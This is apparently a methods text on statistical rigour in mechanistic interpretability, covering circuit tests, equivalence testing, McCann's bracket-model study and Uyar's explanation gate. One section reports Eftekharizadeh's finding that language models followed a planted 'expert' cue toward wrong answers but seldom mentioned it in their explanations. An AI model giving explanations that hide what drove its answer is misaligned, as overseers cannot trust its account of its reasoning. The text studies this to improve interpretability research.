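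| Fail | Pass | These components have the predicted structure. It is not established that the behaviour depends on them. |
| Unscoreable | Pass | These components have the predicted structure. The behaviour's dependence on them is untested. |
| Fail or unscoreable | Fail or unscoreable | No positive claim. |

Researchers can make the same positive claims whether the structural test failed or could not be scored, but only a test that could not be scored may be repaired and run, because it produced no result. If the test worked and the circuit failed it, changing the test and trying again is just searching for a version the circuit passes.

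In the running example, $S$ passed the loss test but failed the structural test, with $p_{\text{struct}} = 0.081$. The researcher may write that the model relies on the heads in $S$ to continue repeated random sequences, but calling $S$ a "putative" or "induction-like" circuit would repeat the failed claim in a weaker form. They also can't say that $S$ contains no induction heads, because its mean prefix-matching score was higher than that of 919 of the 999 random sets, which is weak evidence for the structure.

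Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, trace this limit to unstated assumptions. To conclude from an ablation that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers must assume, for instance, that the ablation didn't activate a dormant parallel route. The argument doesn't depend on how many papers state such assumptions, but Lin and Liu also checked ten interpretability papers and found no section stating them in any of the ten. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the body of a paper had such a section.

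*Verdicts*, part of the online framework Mechanistic Validity, grades mechanistic claims in five tiers, including claims that pass only one of the two tests. A claim with only structural evidence is "proposed", the lowest tier. It moves up to "causally suggestive" if removing the components does more damage than removing a random set of the same size. The next tier, "mechanistically supported", requires evidence of sufficiency, specificity and replication but no structural test. A claim could therefore reach that tier without passing both the loss test and the structural test.

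### Four causes of a structural failure

The heads may work by a different mechanism, or the mechanism may include heads outside $S$. The test may also be at fault, because the measure is poor or there is too little data. It makes sense to check the test first, since any follow-up on the model will probably use the same measurements.

The researcher can check the measure by running it on heads whose structure is already known, such as the induction heads of a small attention-only model. Suppose a bug makes the measure record attention to the earlier copy of the current token instead of to the token after that copy. A perfect induction head would then score close to zero. Testing a known head would expose the bug, and the failure of $S$ would then count as unscoreable.

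To check the power, the researcher needs an interval around the score. Suppose the gate requires every head to have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and the weakest head scores 0.27 on 200 random sequences. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, for averages of scores between 0 and 1. With confidence $1 - \delta$, the average over $n$ independent sequences is within

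$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For 200 sequences and 95% confidence this is 0.096, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37. The head failed the rule, but the data don't show that its true score is below 0.3. Narrowing the margin to 0.03 would take 2,050 sequences. This bound allows for the worst possible variation, and Asiaee's method for adapting to the actual variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in experiments. With the simple bound, the researcher must fix $n$ in advance, because stopping when the score looks good makes the interval invalid. The longer run also counts as a new test and doesn't overturn the first verdict.

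If the test is sound, the mechanism may involve heads outside $S$. For example, six heads might each send 20% of their attention to the right position. None would reach 0.3, yet together they could copy as much as one head that attends there fully. The researcher can extend $S$ by a fixed rule on separate data, then measure whether the larger set's combined output raises the correct token's logit more than random sets of the same size do.

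If the components ranked most important recover about the same share of an effect as random ones, either many components contribute or the measurement has too little power to single any out. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. It compared the top-ranked components with random components of the same kind and layer. To tell the two possibilities apart, the study required two ratios to reach 2 on separate data: the effect divided by its spread, and the top components' recovery divided by the random components'. They came to 0.57 and 1.85, so the measurement could not support a conclusion about how concentrated the effect was.

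To test for a different mechanism, the researcher needs a specific rival account and an input for which the two accounts predict different results. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page for "underdetermined" claims gives the docstring circuit as an example. The circuit may track which variable belongs to which argument, or it may just copy from a fixed distance back. Reordering the variable names relative to the arguments would distinguish between the two accounts.

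A plausible alternative explanation for $S$ is that the heads attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. We can test this by replacing B with C in a sequence where A is followed by B and A appears again later. At the second A, an induction head should now promote C. A head that reads the first A should write almost the same output as before, because the residual stream there can't contain information about a later token. (A little information about the change could still reach the second A through other heads.) If the model is a partly trained checkpoint, the heads may also matter before their final attention pattern forms, and the result may not hold for the finished model.

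### Why a non-significant result does not show absence

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a result of $p = 0.30$ doesn't show that an effect is zero. The study may have been too small to detect one. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they first set the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

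Suppose a head in $S$ barely seems to copy. The researcher measures how much it raises the correct token's logit relative to the other tokens in the sequence, and has decided beforehand that a boost under $\delta = 0.10$ is negligible. A boost of that size raises the odds of the correct token by about 10.5%. If the estimate is $\hat{d}$ with standard error SE, the researcher computes

$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\hat{d} + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\delta - \hat{d}}{\text{SE}}$$

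The effect is negligible at the 5% level if both test statistics exceed 1.645. Both tests must pass, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two p-values, as for the joint gate. The table compares two invented runs with the same estimate, assuming the boost has a standard deviation of 1 across sequences.

| | 400 sequences | 2,500 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated boost | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.02 |
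| Two-sided p-value against zero | 0.42 | 0.046 |
| 90% interval | −0.042 to 0.122 | 0.007 to 0.073 |
| Equivalence p-value | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| Conclusion | Undecided | Boost is negligible |

The effect is not significant in the smaller run, but that run can't rule out a boost above 0.10. In the larger run, the effect is significant but too small to matter. The 90% interval leads to the same conclusion as the two tests because each test is one-tailed at the 5% level.

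If the researcher claims only that the head doesn't copy, the upper test is enough, because a head that lowers the logit doesn't copy either. If the true boost is zero, the full equivalence test needs about 860 sequences for an 80% chance of passing. An ordinary one-sided test needs about 620 for the same chance of detecting a boost of 0.10.

The margin should be justified. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of classifier across ten models with a margin of ±0.03, which is twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015. Other studies report the smallest margin their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does so partly because, with over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. In the example, the smallest supported margins are 0.122 and 0.073.

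Any dataset yields such a margin, so the margin alone doesn't show that an effect is negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" and treats a result with a bound of ±0.427 as inconclusive.

Equivalence tests also depend on what counts as one observation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that one effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The design could detect an effect of 0.335 if its 195 probes counted as separate observations, but they came from only 75 prompts. If extra probes from the same prompt added no information, the detectable effect would be about 0.54, and the test could easily miss a real effect of 0.4. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to the probes.

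### The four-bar study

McCann's study of a bracket-tracking transformer shows what can be claimed after the structural test fails. The two-layer model has 104,448 parameters and reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position it outputs the current token, the number of open brackets, and whether the sequence has broken the rules so far. McCann's explanation is the trained weights themselves, with labels for the parts, such as "depth counter" for one attention head.

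| Bar | Measure | Threshold | First model | Four other models compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Average divergence between expected and actual outputs | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190 |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in any set of weights, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching one component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.524 to 0.694 |
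| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured losses after ablating one component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as the causal bar |

The behavioural near-miss is less damaging to the explanation than it looks. In practice the behavioural test compares the model with the exact answers of an ideal algorithm, so 0.000174 means that the model gave the right answer a typical probability of 99.983% instead of the required 99.99%. Most of the shortfall came from the bracket count, where the model splits a little probability between neighbouring depths. The labelled weights are the model's own weights, so they split probability in the same way and were never at risk of missing the bar that the ideal algorithm missed.

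Three bars pass trivially on the first model. The parametric bar does so because it compares the weights with themselves. For the causal and predictive bars, McCann had planned to predict each component's effect from its gradient, but the predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five models (−0.218, −0.194 and −0.632). Gradients are small and noisy once training has converged. McCann switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a component's average output to its actual output. By a mathematical theorem, the total equals the effect of replacing the output with its average, apart from a small numerical error, so the new measure couldn't fail.

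McCann also built a decoy by averaging the output weights for pairs of neighbouring depths, so that the model could no longer distinguish 0 open brackets from 1, or 2 from 3. The behavioural divergence rose almost a thousandfold, and the parametric difference rose from 0 to 0.357. These two criteria can therefore reject a wrong model, although any accuracy test would also have rejected a model this badly damaged.

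The structural tests had a realistic chance of failing in comparisons between models. McCann trained four more models from different random starts, keeping the input and output weights fixed at the first model's values, then searched for the reordering and rotation of each model's parts that made it most like the first. Three of the four met the behavioural limit, but all four exceeded the parametric limit by a factor of more than 260, and the first model's component effects predicted theirs poorly. These failures are evidence against the claim that training produces the same weights and component roles each time, but the explanation of the first model could still be right.

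### The rotation hypothesis

McCann also trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than guessing their average would. Matching the features had suggested that the models were very similar, since at least 98% of features at the later points in the network had a counterpart in the other model by the usual standard.

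McCann proposed that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. Let $A_0$ and $A_N$ be the first model's and another model's activations on the same text, centred on zero. The best rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F$$

where $O$ can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles. After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance in the other models' activations.

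McCann's own noise baseline makes this result less impressive. Random noise with a matching mean and covariance scored between 94% and 98% on the same measure, so a rotation that only lines up the directions in which the activations vary most would also score high, whether or not the models share features.

A more specific test checks whether matching features are active on the same tokens. In the bracket models, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 before rotation and from 0.27 to 0.74 after it, compared with at least 0.96 for a model matched with itself. In nine independently trained Pythia models with 70 million parameters, the average rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. Rotation explains much of the difference between models, but not enough to claim that they are the same up to a rotation.

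McCann also claims that the rotations are uniformly random, partly because a test found no difference between their eigenvalues and those of random rotations ($p = 1.000$). But a non-significant result doesn't show that the two distributions match. The p-value isn't reliable either, because the test assumes independent values, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix tend to spread out evenly. The largest gap between the two distributions was 0.0027, whereas independent samples of these sizes would typically differ by about 0.013.

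Rotations that are far from random can also pass the test. Shifting each of the 512 coordinates one place along, with the last moving to the front, would give evenly spaced eigenvalues. This shift would also match the random prediction on McCann's other main check, the distance from no rotation. McCann separately rules out simple reorderings, but the same shift in a different basis would pass all three checks.

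### Discovery or rescue

The rotation hypothesis could be a discovery or a way to save the idea that these models share a mechanism after it failed to meet the bars. Mechanistic Validity cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme progressive if it makes new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerative if it only accommodates known facts. In practice, researchers can test the rotation hypothesis by checking whether it succeeds on data that didn't suggest it.

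Part of the rotation hypothesis meets this test. It came from five bracket models that shared input and output weights. McCann then trained five more that shared no weights, and a fitted rotation again raised the autoencoder's score from below zero to at least 96.5%. On the Pythia models, which have a different architecture and training data, the scores were between 85% and 99%. These are new models, although the score has the weakness that the noise baseline revealed.

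The hypothesis also predicts that a steering vector from one model will work in another once it has been rotated. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann describes this prediction as qualitatively confirmed, but it remains untested because the experiment did not rotate the vectors. The unrotated vectors had disproportionate effects, which is consistent with the hypothesis but also with any other reason for the models' coordinates to differ.

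McCann doesn't use the hypothesis to change the original verdicts. A further search for a rotation that would align both weights and activations left the parametric difference about 280 times over the limit, and McCann reports that the bar was not met. The result might pass a new bar that ignored rotations, but that would be a different test and would need its own data. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page for "disconfirmed" claims also treats a revised claim as a new one. Eftekharizadeh applies the same idea to methods. If a method fails on the final test data, the researcher may not try another on the same data, because one success after a long series of attempts is not evidence.

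In the running example, the researcher might notice that the heads in $S$ attend to earlier copies of the current token and rename them a "duplicate-token circuit". Measuring the same attention on new random sequences would be a weak test, since the pattern will almost certainly repeat. The B-to-C edit is a better test because the new name predicts an outcome that the researcher hasn't seen.

### "Not established" and "disconfirmed"

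Eftekharizadeh uses an asymmetric rule in which a positive result can support a claim only if it passes its control, but a failed control supports only the verdict "not established". In the study, models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this cue, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they seldom mentioned the expert when they explained their answers.

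To see whether the explanation still depended on the cue, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, then edited the activations along it. An effect of 1 would mean that the edit had as much effect as changing the cue itself. The main control was a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels. Passing the test required 95% confidence that the scrambled direction had less than half the real direction's effect.

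In Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction had an effect of 0.0028, with a 95% interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. This was clearly larger than the effect of random directions with similar geometry, but scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of it, so the real direction failed the structural test. Under the rule, we still can't conclude that the explanation ignores the cue, because another layer, a different set of directions or a nonlinear code might carry the information.

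A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed with one type of edit. Eftekharizadeh warns that the real edits were about 3 times as large as one control's edits and about 12 times as large as the other's, which could explain the difference in effect. The effect was also only 0.00047, less than 0.05% of the cue's natural effect. The study treats a control's effect as practically zero if it lies within ±0.10, a limit more than 200 times this effect. The model would have failed if the test had required a minimum effect size.

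Mechanistic Validity has a separate "disconfirmed" verdict for evidence against a claim. It applies when a specific prediction fails, when a better method shows that the finding was an artefact, or when the supposed mechanism can't be separated from other processing. The paper gives this verdict to the claim that the IOI circuit is sufficient on its own, because the circuit's score drops sharply under resampling. That seems too strong, since resampling itself does damage and isn't clearly the better method. The framework's overview describes the same result only as a downgrade.

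The two approaches suit different claims. Testing one route can't refute "The explanation uses the cue somehow", because there are countless other routes the explanation could use. "These three heads are induction heads" makes a definite prediction about three components, so a good test can refute it. In the invented equivalence test, the run with 2,500 sequences would disconfirm the claim that the head copies, at least on that kind of sequence, while the run with 400 would leave the claim not established. The running example's $p_{\text{struct}}$ of 0.081 doesn't disconfirm anything.

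Equivalence tests can also strengthen a "not established" verdict without overstating it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of erasing the cue direction had a 95% interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. Eftekharizadeh could fairly say that this edit has a negligible effect on the measure used, but the explanation might still depend on the cue in some other way.

### A gate that the right answer failed

A failure is evidence against a claim only if true claims usually pass. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a false claim passes, then

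$$\text{odds after failure} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{power}}{1 - \alpha}$$

Two independent tests with 80% power each have a joint power of 64%. With that joint power and $\alpha = 0.05$, a failure lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 27%. If the power is only 5%, a failure leaves the probability at 50%.

Uyar, in *What Survives Control Calibration?*, tested a strict gate for high-level explanations of a network. Each candidate links the variables of a simple algorithm to places in the network. Its score is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation plus the number needed to record its errors on interventions that weren't used to fit it:

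$$L_{\text{tot}} = L_{\text{struct}} + L_{\text{res}}$$

Fewer bits are better. Uyar compared each candidate with deliberately wrong explanations of similar complexity, which used random places in the network, shuffled data or an untrained model. The benchmark was roughly the error score that only the best 5% of wrong explanations reach. To pass, a candidate had to do three things:

- come within 0.01 bits per example of the best total score
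- make significantly smaller errors than the benchmark on test data
- do better than the benchmark on a different kind of data, without refitting

| Setting | Candidates scored, out of 120 | Closest comparable candidate's distance from the best score | Its advantage on test data | Its advantage on different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial system with a planted algorithm | 120 | 2.008 | 0 | 0 |
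| Small transformer trained on IOI | 116 | 0.066 | −0.155 | −15.58 |
| GPT-2 small on IOI | 92 | 0.198 | −2.34 | −37.02 |

No candidate passed in any setting, and none could have. To pass, a candidate had to score within 0.01 bits of the best and have a benchmark set by wrong explanations at its level of complexity. In each setting, only the best-scoring candidate met the first condition, and there were always too few wrong explanations to set its benchmark, so it was ineligible. Uyar therefore recommends reporting ineligible candidates separately from those that lose to the controls.

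The planted setting is the most revealing because Uyar knew the right answer. The exact planted explanation had a benchmark, but its advantage was zero on both kinds of data, so it failed the gate, which required an advantage above zero. Some of the wrong explanations may also have predicted the outputs perfectly, which would leave the true one no room to do better.

The negative scores in the two trained models mean that the closest comparable candidates predicted worse than the best controls. But the gate's overall verdict is almost no evidence about whether GPT-2 small uses one of the proposed algorithms, because the gate also rejected an algorithm that was certainly present. Uyar draws a similar lesson and asks that future standards be shown to pass planted targets.

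A joint gate for induction needs the same positive control. The researcher could build transformers with a known induction circuit and run the whole procedure on them, including the selection of heads. One pass would show that passing is possible, and if 14 independently built circuits all pass, the researcher can be 95% confident that the gate passes at least 80% of circuits of that kind. They could then weaken the planted heads step by step to find the weakest circuit the gate can detect.

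Planted circuits are usually cleaner than trained ones, so these figures are likely optimistic. A positive control can also be too easy. Eftekharizadeh checked the component-ranking method on a different cue, where the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a large effect. This shows the method can find large effects, but the effects on explanations were much smaller.

The researcher should run the positive control before looking at the real model, while they can still correct a gate that is too strict. If they discover only afterwards that the planted circuit fails, the real model's result should change from "fail" to "unscoreable".
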